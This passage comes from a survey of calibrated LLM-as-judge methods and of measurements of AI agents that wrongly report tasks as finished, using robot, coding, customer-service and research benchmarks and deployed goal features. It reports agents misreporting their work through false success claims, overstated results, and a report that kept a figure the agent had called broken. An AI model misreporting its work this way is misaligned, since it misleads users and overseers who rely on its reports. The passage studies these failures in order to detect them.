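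Varying the prompt was enough for most of the improvement, even without imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random preferences, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 11.3 points. They also measured semantic entropy across 20 explanations that Mistral wrote for each verdict. This method separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well than simulated annotators did on AlpacaEval and about equally well on summaries, and it required much more computation.

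The judges form a cascade from cheap to strong. Mistral 7B evaluates each comparison first, and if its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. Each judge's cut-off is calibrated separately, using only cases that the earlier judges declined. Each judge gets a third of $\delta$, so the total risk of missing the target stays within $\delta$.

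The researchers tested the cascade on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They set a 90% agreement target and randomly split the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting any confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, using the observed rate without an upper limit | 57.7% | 47.5% |
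| Cascade with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The 90.8% is consistent with $\delta = 0.1$, which requires at least 90% of runs to meet the target. Relying on the observed rate gave similar coverage but missed the target in more than half of the runs. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies, the cascade met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs at 63.2% coverage, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

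With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one, it cost about a third less than that GPT-4 baseline, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

### What later methods improved

These judges are now several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem with confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) again found that judges' confidence was well above their accuracy. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges comparing search results had almost the same average confidence in right and wrong verdicts. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order of the two results flipped the verdict, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

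Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn this weakness into a signal. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities that the first answer is better:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_{\text{original}} + p_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

A judge that gives 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other averages 0.5, the highest possible uncertainty. Across four open models and three benchmarks, the chance that a right verdict had a higher score than a wrong one was 69% to 82%. When the judge stated its confidence as a number, the chance was 45% to 50%, no better than guessing. Two calls in opposite orders also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than five simulated annotators did, though the researchers ran this comparison only on the two smaller judges.

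*SCOPE* also has a simpler calibration rule. It accepts a cut-off if

$$k \le \alpha n - 1$$

so with a 10% target, 40 cases may include up to three disagreements and 300 may include up to 29. Both 2 in 40 and 27 in 300 pass, although Jung and colleagues' rule rejects them. The price is a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many possible calibration sets and says less about the one set that a council would actually have. With a 10% target, the average error was 9.7% to 9.9%. An average so close to the target suggests that individual runs often exceeded it.

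Coverage at that target ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench, where the comparisons are easier for these judges. At a 5% target, Llama 3.1 70B could decide only 7.2% of the MT-Bench cases. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) had less success with the original method when they reran it using two cascades of open models on four datasets. It met an 85% target in 37% to 91% of runs, depending on the dataset and cascade. They then trained a small neural network to rank verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them, using about 3,000 extra examples per dataset. With this ranking, the method met the target in 43% to 95% of runs, but only two of the eight combinations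 reached 90%, the same number as before.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence that doesn't always rise with human agreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A search that tries cut-offs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure should stay within its error limit even if the confidence ranks cases badly. Bad ranking should mainly reduce coverage. With plain token probability on one dataset, none of their 1,000 reruns met the target, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem if the calibration and test cases were random splits of the same data.

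A revision loop may also produce more than two drafts. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose among 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They measured how often a stricter confidence cut-off gave lower agreement than a looser one. A rate of 0 means never, and about 0.5 means the order is random. For one large judge on TL;DR, the rate rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. To address this, they make a shortlist that probably contains the human favourite, then either pick one draft from it or abstain. Within the shortlist, the rate was 0.02 or less.

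The two stages each have an error allowance, and the agreement they promise is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$$

If each stage has an error rate of 5%, the combined guarantee is about 90%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the favourite when the second stage is confident.

Calibration can change which judges are worth keeping. In *PRIMEAPE*, a simple vote of five judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone, but *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that a calibrated panel can do better with its weak judges than without them. Calibrating the panel also requires comparisons with known answers.

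### Doubtful cases and disputed cases

In *Trust or Escalate*, people agreed less about the cases on which the system abstained. The majority view received 81.5% of the votes on those cases on average, compared with 90.2% on the cases the system decided. This suggests that the system tended to abstain on harder cases, but asking one more person about such a case may add another opinion without settling it.

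*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two reasons for doubt. Suppose a judge predicts that half of the councillors would find the briefing fair to both options. The total uncertainty looks the same whether or not any councillors have voted. If a hundred have already split evenly, the doubt comes from real disagreement, and more votes won't remove it. If nobody has voted and the even split is the judge's guess, a few votes could change the prediction a great deal.

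Lail, who works at the evaluation company Composo AI, tested GPT-5.6 Terra as a judge on 500 three-sided dice with different biases. The model read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The error in the table is the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Description of the die | Average error | Stated confidence out of 100 |
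|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Indicates a direction | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information and not very confident when it was almost exactly right. It may have assumed that a die without a description was fair. A cut-off based on its confidence would have released the guesses and escalated the good predictions.

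The same judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, but its predictions of how the labels would split were far off. Lail's method sent the tenth of the pairs where the judge seemed most ignorant for extra labels, which removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing the pairs with the highest total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing those with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so on real data Lail's more complex method added little.

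Dip and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a second pass would repair an answer, rather than whether the answer was correct. On competition maths, rechecking only the answers that scored above a cut-off gave 76.3% accuracy, about the same as rechecking all of them, and spoiled 1.0% of answers instead of 2.2%. A classifier using only simple signals, such as whether the first attempt had run out of tokens, did nearly as well as one built on a language model. On school maths, 38 of 1,319 first attempts had run out of tokens, and rechecking these raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Rechecking every completed attempt lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

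### A correct verdict on two bad briefings

Jung and colleagues guarantee only agreement with people about which answer is better, so their guarantee can hold even when neither answer is fit to send. Suppose two drafts of the pool briefing both leave out the choice between the roof and closure, but one is clearer. The judge correctly prefers the clearer draft with high confidence, and nine out of ten officers would agree, but neither draft is finished. Badshah and colleagues leave judgements of a single answer to future work.

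The mathematics would work just as well for the question "is this good enough to send?" The council would need a few hundred briefings with trusted answers to that question, and it would have to calibrate on the approvals alone. For example, if 200 confident verdicts included 150 rejections with 5 errors and 50 approvals with 15 errors, the overall error rate would be 10%, but 30% of the briefings sent would be bad.

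An average can also hide poor agreement on one kind of task. If 900 accepted verdicts concern short emails and agree with people 92% of the time, and 100 concern briefings and agree 72% of the time, the overall agreement is 90%. An office that mostly writes emails would meet its target even though the judge disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the briefings.

All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one departure by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. They still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, with coverage of 55.4%. This is encouraging for a council that changes its model, but both sets came from the same platform and had the same kinds of questions. A revision loop is a harder test, because the judge may approve a tenth draft for reasons that were rare among the first drafts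 in the calibration set.

Another gap is that *Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* both excluded ties from most of their tests, even though two successive drafts of a briefing will often be equally good.

### Answers that are confident and wrong

Any confidence cut-off lets through the errors the model is most confident in. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many such errors three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters made. The models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark of financial questions built on company filings. A typical question requires the model to find two or three figures and calculate a change or a ratio, and a program can grade the answer.

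Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all gave the same number, which means its semantic entropy was zero. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were still wrong. These confident errors made up 19% of all answers for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma 2 9B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang then tested which signals could still find them. The output-based signals were token probabilities and the true-or-false question, separately and in combination. The probe averaged the activations at two thirds of the model's depth over the whole answer and turned the average $\bar{h}$ into a score between 0 and 1:

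$$m = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ were trained on graded answers, with different filings for training and testing. A second probe read the activations just before the model began to answer.

Reviewers can check only a limited number of answers. For each signal, the table gives the share of confident errors they would find by checking the 20% of all answers that the signal rated most doubtful.

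| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| All output-based signals combined | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Probe before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Probe over the answer | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Choosing answers at random would find 20%. For Llama, the output-based signals did much worse because they directed reviewers to visibly uncertain answers, which made up about two thirds of its total. The most misleading errors therefore got the least attention. This was still a defensible use of reviewers' time, since the same signals caught 36% to 38% of all Llama's errors, and the probe over the answer caught 38%.

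For Qwen, about 190 of 1,000 answers would be confident errors. Checking 200 answers would find about 44 of these errors with the true-or-false question and about 76 with the probe, leaving about 114 undetected even with the probe.

The probe outperformed the output-based signals most on wrong calculations and wrong signs, such as a fall in revenue reported as a rise. Some of its success may come from surface features of the text. In a smaller trial, Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights. That probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62.5% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for the probes on trained models when answers were confident.

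The probes also didn't carry over to new tasks. When Wang trained one on FinQA and tested it on another set of financial questions, or the reverse, it usually did worse than the output-based signals. A council would therefore need a new probe for its briefings, trained on briefings already marked as right or wrong. It would also have to run the model on its own computers to read the activations.

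## Measurements of agents that wrongly say they are finished

A confidence cut-off sorts outputs that a system has already produced, but an agent also has to decide when to stop working. The person who gave it the task often reads only its closing message. No test can prove that message false when the task is to write a briefing, so the clearest measurements come from tasks where a program can check whether the work is finished.

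### A checker that the agent can't see

In these experiments, a program checks whether the agent reached its goal, the agent never sees the verdict, and the agent must declare when it is done. The verdict has to stay hidden because the agent could otherwise just repeat it. Comparing the declaration with the verdict gives four main outcomes:

- Right claim: the agent reached the goal and says so.
- False completion: the agent says it reached the goal, but it didn't.
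- Admitted failure: the agent missed the goal and says so.
- Success never reported: the agent reached the goal but kept working until it hit a limit.

An agent can also report failure after succeeding, which seems to be rare, or fail without reporting an outcome. An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish false completions from admitted failures, though only false completions mislead the user. *From Language to Action* (2026) compares claimed and actual success for a simulated robot and warns that models can wrongly judge that they have succeeded.

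### Reaching a goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in simulated homes. The agent might have to turn on a lamp, or look at an object and report whether it is open or closed. At each step it gets one image from its own viewpoint, and no signal confirms that its last action worked. It must end the task with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed" before it runs out of steps.

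VIGIL gives each task two scores. $W$ is 1 if the goal holds at the end and 0 if it doesn't. The second score also requires a correct report:

$$B = W \times \mathbb{1}[\text{the agent ends with a correct report}]$$

The average of $W - B$ is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal but didn't report it correctly. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Goal reached ($W$) | Goal reached and correctly reported ($B$) | Difference in points |
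|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao correctly reported more than twice as many of its successes. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and never reported it in 201 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 577 and failed to report it in 4. InternVL mostly kept moving around the house after it had succeeded. A lack of time alone probably doesn't explain its missed reports, because every model's correct reports came, on average, within two steps of reaching the goal.

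An agent's reports can be unreliable even when the difference between its scores is small. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, has a difference of only 4.1 points, but it made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes. The difference covers only the goals an agent reached, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached few. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the scene or reported success just to end the task, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

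Agents might also fail to report because they use up their steps on obstacles. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran the tasks with two extra signals after each action. One showed the agent when an object was too far away to reach, and the other showed when something blocked its path. Neither showed whether the agent had reached its goal.

With the signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in 13.9 percentage points more episodes and correctly reported it in 13.0 points more. Three other models also made large gains on both scores. The remaining six gained little in correctly reported successes:

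- InternVL met a blocked path 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 1.5 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 23.0 points fewer episodes. It also ran out of steps without reporting in 8.5 points more, and its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points.

Obstacles therefore explain part of the problem for some models and very little of it for others. The set-up may explain some of the rest. The agents could look back over only 20 turns, while the longest tasks allowed 40 steps. An agent that has to file a report may also make errors that would not show up if it only had to press a stop button.

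### Admitting failure

Neither of VIGIL's scores gives credit for admitting failure, although a user would much rather get an honest admission than a false claim of success. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts both honest admissions and false claims. Its 25 tasks require a model to write programs that control a simulated two-armed robot, for example to stack objects or hand one over. The model gets camera images and contact signals and can revise its program as it goes. To finish, it calls a function named "done" and states whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the physical result.

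Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and passes its commands to the robot. Each combination attempted each task three times, for a total of 75 attempts per combination. The table shows the three most successful.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
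| Ended with a "done" call | 72 | 63 | 54 |
| Ended with a correct claim | 68 | 50 | 42 |
| Goal reached | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Goal reached, success reported | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Goal reached, failure reported | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal reached, nothing reported | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Goal missed | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Goal missed, failure admitted | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Goal missed, success claimed | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Goal missed, nothing reported | 3 | 11 | 18 |

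When these agents reached the goal, they usually said so. When they failed, they differed much more in how often they claimed success. Of Astra's 57 claims of success, 3 were false (5%), compared with 13 of 49 for Opus in the benchmark's harness (27%) and 11 of 41 for Opus in Claude Code (27%). Astra's rate was lower partly because it failed less often and so had fewer chances to make a false claim.

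All the attempts without a claim in the table ended because the agent hit a limit on tool calls or on the robot's operating time, so nobody knows what it would have declared. Including these attempts can distort comparisons. Opus made false claims in 34% of all its failed attempts in the benchmark's harness and 27% in Claude Code, but the second figure is lower because more of the failed attempts in Claude Code hit a limit first, not because Claude Code made Opus more honest. Among only the failed attempts in which Opus declared anything, the shares were 13 of 27 and 11 of 23, both 48%. If Opus had gone on to claim success in all 18 of the failed Claude Code attempts that hit a limit, its share of false claims there would have been 71%.

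Claude Sonnet 5 is the extreme case. It did not claim to be finished in 70 of its 75 attempts, and in 69 of those 70, this was because of a limit. Those attempts provide almost no evidence of whether it can tell when it has finished.

The numbers are small, and each task had only one fixed scene. Lyu and colleagues ran Astra only in Codex CLI, so some of its advantage may come from the harness.

### When the closing message sounds confident

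*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines work that is mostly conversation, using 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program checked whether the final state of the system matched what the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), or about 6% of all runs, the agent ended by claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

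False claims made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that letting a second party verify the work could reduce false claims, but the telecoms tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

Advani identified false claims by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". These labels matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In a second benchmark, agents write "success" or "fail" in a database, so identifying their claims doesn't depend on wording. Agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs (76%). These agents used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani excluded two agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

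Separate judge models did not reliably detect false claims of success. Five of them read customer service transcripts and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how often a judge found a false success more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50%. No judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language also made judges more likely to accept a run as complete.

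A simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached 83% on new tasks. It had no access to the database either, so it must have learned which wording tends to go with failure in these particular settings. A council could use a similar classifier to choose which briefings to review first, but the council would need labelled examples of its own failures to train it.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

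Like the taxonomies described earlier, the one in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates stopping too early from carrying on too long. A robot that wanders after turning on a lamp mostly wastes time, but an agent that carries on using a computer can spoil finished work.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a desktop agent to use in their ordinary work for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word and Excel. GPT-5 ran the agent during the study, and the researchers later tried the same commands with four other models. Four people judged the results because no program could check such varied requests.

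GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 431, getting through an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps. In 76 of those 431 (17.6%), it stopped too early, continued without effect or repeated an action. Across all five models, these errors occurred in 410 of 2,148 partly completed commands (19.1%). These figures combine the three errors, so they don't show how often an agent stopped too early.

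In one case, the user wanted a new Excel sheet. The agent created it but kept adding sheets instead of declaring that it had finished. A sighted user might notice this at a glance, but someone using a screen reader would have to search for the extra sheets. In another case, the agent opened the export menu in Word and chose PDF but never clicked the final "Save" button, so it produced no file.

An admission of failure can also mislead. When a user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent wrongly reported that no such option existed. It was right that it hadn't completed the task, but its explanation could have persuaded the user to give up on something possible.

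*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to a briefing. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 research tasks, which ran from choosing an approach to writing and reviewing a report. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, with no score for the agent to improve. A judging agent read the logs, code, data and report from each run and marked which of 45 kinds of failure had occurred.

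In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and submitted its conclusion unchanged. Stopping too early was much less common. Together with two other failures to change a plan, it made up only about 3% of the 12,712 failures found.

One agent reported that a simple method for forecasting the energy used by heating and cooling had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. The neural network had learned so little that it was hardly better than always predicting the average. In its review of the work, the agent called this baseline "almost certainly broken" and the main result uninterpretable, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

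This agent had already found the evidence that its work wasn't finished, so a better judge would not necessarily have helped. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding system could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this. Their figure of 660 is uncertain because even human experts found failures of this kind harder to label, although the judging agent agreed with them reasonably well on 50 runs. Limits on time and tokens may also have caused some of the early stops.

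### What coding agents tell developers

Experimenters choose their tasks in advance, so their results may not match what happens in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between software developers and agents from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. The researchers define an unfaithful claim as a statement about the agent's own work that the agent's records contradict or don't support.

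One study of the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make began with 1,221 cases that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. It kept those in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This gave 395 claims, 339 of which had records clear enough to classify.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Claims | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
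| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent says all changes are in place when part of a page still has the old controls |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents a possible cause of a fault as an established one |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | The agent calls a new version healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

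The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted changes added to a pull request, a proposed update to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request hadn't changed. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

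In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the program started. The plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should now start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin hung again on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest it would have been more accurate to tell the user that the plugin had passed a test with the stand-in but that nobody had yet checked a real start.

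Both agents had passed real tests, but those tests didn't cover everything the agents claimed. The users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to correct such problems, with a median of three.

The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be unfaithful, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate success. To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and annotated 435 work reports from it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. The 37% covers errors of every kind, including a wrong count in an otherwise accurate report. Multiplying it by the 69.3% would not give the share of reports that overstate success, because the 69.3% comes from unfaithful claims that a user had noticed and the agent had admitted.

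Even the 37% applies only to this sample. Developers who share their logs are probably not typical, and the researchers couldn't always tell from the records whether a claim was true.

### Checking a report against the records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each with the agent's earlier actions and results. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

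| Measure | FaithDetector | Same model with a simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| Average of F1 for unfaithful and faithful claims | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, which is high only if both are high:

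$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One report described an entity list with "infinite scroll", but the page had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, and the simple request didn't. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms, such as when it required separate confirmation of a file that a successful installation would normally create.

FaithDetector's results look much better than those of Advani's judges, but the studies are hard to compare. Advani's judges were older models that gave one verdict on a whole run, while FaithDetector used a newer model to check individual claims. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations could share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

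### What carries over to a briefing

The same kind of check could work on parts of the pool briefing. If the agent tells the council officer in its closing message that it has read all twelve sources, its log may show that it opened only seven. If the agent says the briefing compares costs, a program or a person can look for two prices in the text.

But in the tests with a hidden checker, someone had already turned the goal into a condition that a program could verify. The results show whether an agent reads and reports the evidence that it has met that condition, but not whether it would have understood what the officer wanted. An agent that never made a false claim in those tests could still write two pages on the history of the pool instead of what the officer wanted, and sincerely report that the briefing was finished.

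The error rates don't apply to briefings either. An agent writing a briefing has no failed test or missing database entry to show that the work is unfinished, so false completion might well be more common. A council could measure part of this by having officers list their requirements for fifty briefings, such as both options and both costs, and hiding the lists from the agent. It could then count how often the agent declared a briefing finished when a listed requirement was missing.

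## How deployed products decide that a task is done

Companies that sell agents have had to choose stopping rules without a test like this for briefings. Their accounts of these choices describe what they built and noticed but seldom include a controlled comparison. The companies also have an interest in making their products look good.

### Grading web designs

One of the most detailed accounts is an engineering post that Anthropic published in March 2026. It describes an effort to get Claude to design better web pages and build whole applications without help. Agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test could show that the praise was wrong.

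The author therefore had one agent build each page and a separate judge grade it on four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and familiar AI habits, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast and other technical details are sound.
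- Functionality: whether users can find what they need and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality counted for more than the other two criteria because Claude already did well on those. The prompt included examples with detailed scores to bring the judge's verdicts closer to the author's preferences. The judge opened each page in a browser, tried it out and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started a different one. Runs had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

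Scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better, but the author regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one, so returning the final draft would sometimes have been a mistake. Stopping early would also have missed a major redesign in a run on a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. The ninth version was polished but much as the author expected, and the tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery in which visitors walk through doorways from room to room.

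The generator also had the criteria in its prompt, and the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look. Even the first versions, made before the judge gave any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without such a prompt, so the feedback doesn't explain all of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require runs in which the generator had the criteria but no judge. Other people would also need to rate the pages, because the author both shaped the judge's taste and assessed the results.

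### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

The author then applied the same idea to software, using Claude Opus 4.5. A third agent, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator built the application in sprints, adding one feature in each.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The judge reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on what "done" would mean. Anthropic calls this agreement a sprint contract. The contract was necessary because the planner kept the specification general, so that an early mistake in the details wouldn't spread through the whole build. The contracts were much more specific. When the system built a video game maker, one sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

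After each sprint, the judge used the running program as a person would. The sprint failed if the score on any criterion fell below its threshold, so a good-looking design could not make up for a broken feature, as it could have if the judge had averaged the scores. But both parties to the contract were models, and if the contract had specified the wrong feature, the judge would have tested for it anyway.

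The judge needed several rounds of tuning. At first it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Anthropic checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. The company found this much easier than making a generator critical of its own work, but the tuned judge still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

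Asked to build a game maker, a single agent produced one whose games ignored the player's controls. The system with three agents produced one whose games worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covers only one request, and the two systems also differed in planning and spending, so it can't show how much the judge contributed.

### Less judging for a stronger model

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, parts of the system were removed one at a time to see which still helped. The new model could build an application without dividing the work into sprints, so the judge graded only completed builds. For tasks the model could do reliably by itself, the judge had become an unnecessary expense.

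The judge still found gaps in harder work. One run, which took about four hours and cost $124, produced a program for composing and recording music. The judge's first check found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and its second found that the record button didn't work. Claude can't hear, so the judge was less useful for assessing whether the music sounded good.

This fits the cost formula for reviews, in which a check is worth running only when an error is likely enough. That likelihood depends on the model, so developers have to reconsider the decision whenever they switch models. The same applies to other safeguards. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Handing the work to a fresh agent with written notes solved this, but Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it and didn't need the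 handover.

### Who declares the work finished

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a coding agent with a "/goal" command, which keeps the agent working until it meets a stated objective. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's version to 30 April 2026, and gihyo.jp (2026) reports that it became generally available on 21 May. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies released the command within days of each other but disagreed about who declares the work done. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service has an "outcomes" feature with a third way of deciding when work is done.

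| | Codex Goals | Claude Code /goal | Managed Agents outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The model doing the work | A separate small model, after each turn | A new grader in each round, with the same model as the writer |
| What the judge can see | The whole working session, plus any files and test results it opens | The stated condition and the conversation | The rubric and the output, plus any files and web pages it opens |
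| Possible verdicts | Complete or blocked, otherwise it continues | Met, not yet met or impossible | Satisfied, needs revision or failed |
| When the budget ends | The goal becomes "budget-limited" and the model summarises its progress | Depends on a limit that the user writes into the condition | The loop stops after 3 rounds by default and 20 at most |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the text of a goal as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. If the goal is unmet when a turn ends, Codex can start another turn by itself. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that before the model judges a goal complete, it must compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as files, logs and test results, rather than rely on a belief that the work is probably done.

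According to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's outside reading of Codex's source code, a hidden prompt tells the model to treat completion as unproven and not to redefine success around the work it has already done. The model may mark a goal as complete or blocked, but it may choose "blocked" only after meeting the same obstacle in three consecutive turns. The user and the software control the other states. In another outside reading, *Codex Source Dive (II)*, luna-shi considers this division necessary to prevent the model from rewriting its own contract. The instructions are meant to prevent both early stopping and giving up too easily, but the model that did the work still judges whether it is finished. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition.

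Claude Code uses a second model to decide whether a task is done. After each turn, this model reads the user's completion condition and the conversation so far, then returns a verdict with a short reason, which the agent uses as guidance for its next turn. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the second model can't run commands or open files. The condition must therefore be something the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test result printed in the conversation.

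In May 2026, VentureBeat described a judge with only two decisions, done or not done. Anthropic's documentation now lists a third, "impossible", which ends the run and records it as failed. That verdict might have shortened Li's run, in which a judge kept sending the agent back to pursue an unreachable page score. But the judge could now also give up on a task that the agent could have finished.

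In Anthropic's outcomes feature, the user gives the writer a task description and the grader a rubric. The grader marks each criterion separately and returns its explanation to the writer. A "failed" result means that the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the grader has its own context window so that the writer's choices don't influence it. The grader therefore doesn't see the writer's arguments, but if it runs on the same model, it may still misread the task in the same way.

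### A research brief in three rounds

In *Outcomes*, a tutorial from Anthropic, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate the grader on a task much like the pool briefing. They asked for a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, covering seven topics and citing no more than six sources. The rubric defined adequate coverage of each topic. The grader also had to open every source, find the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

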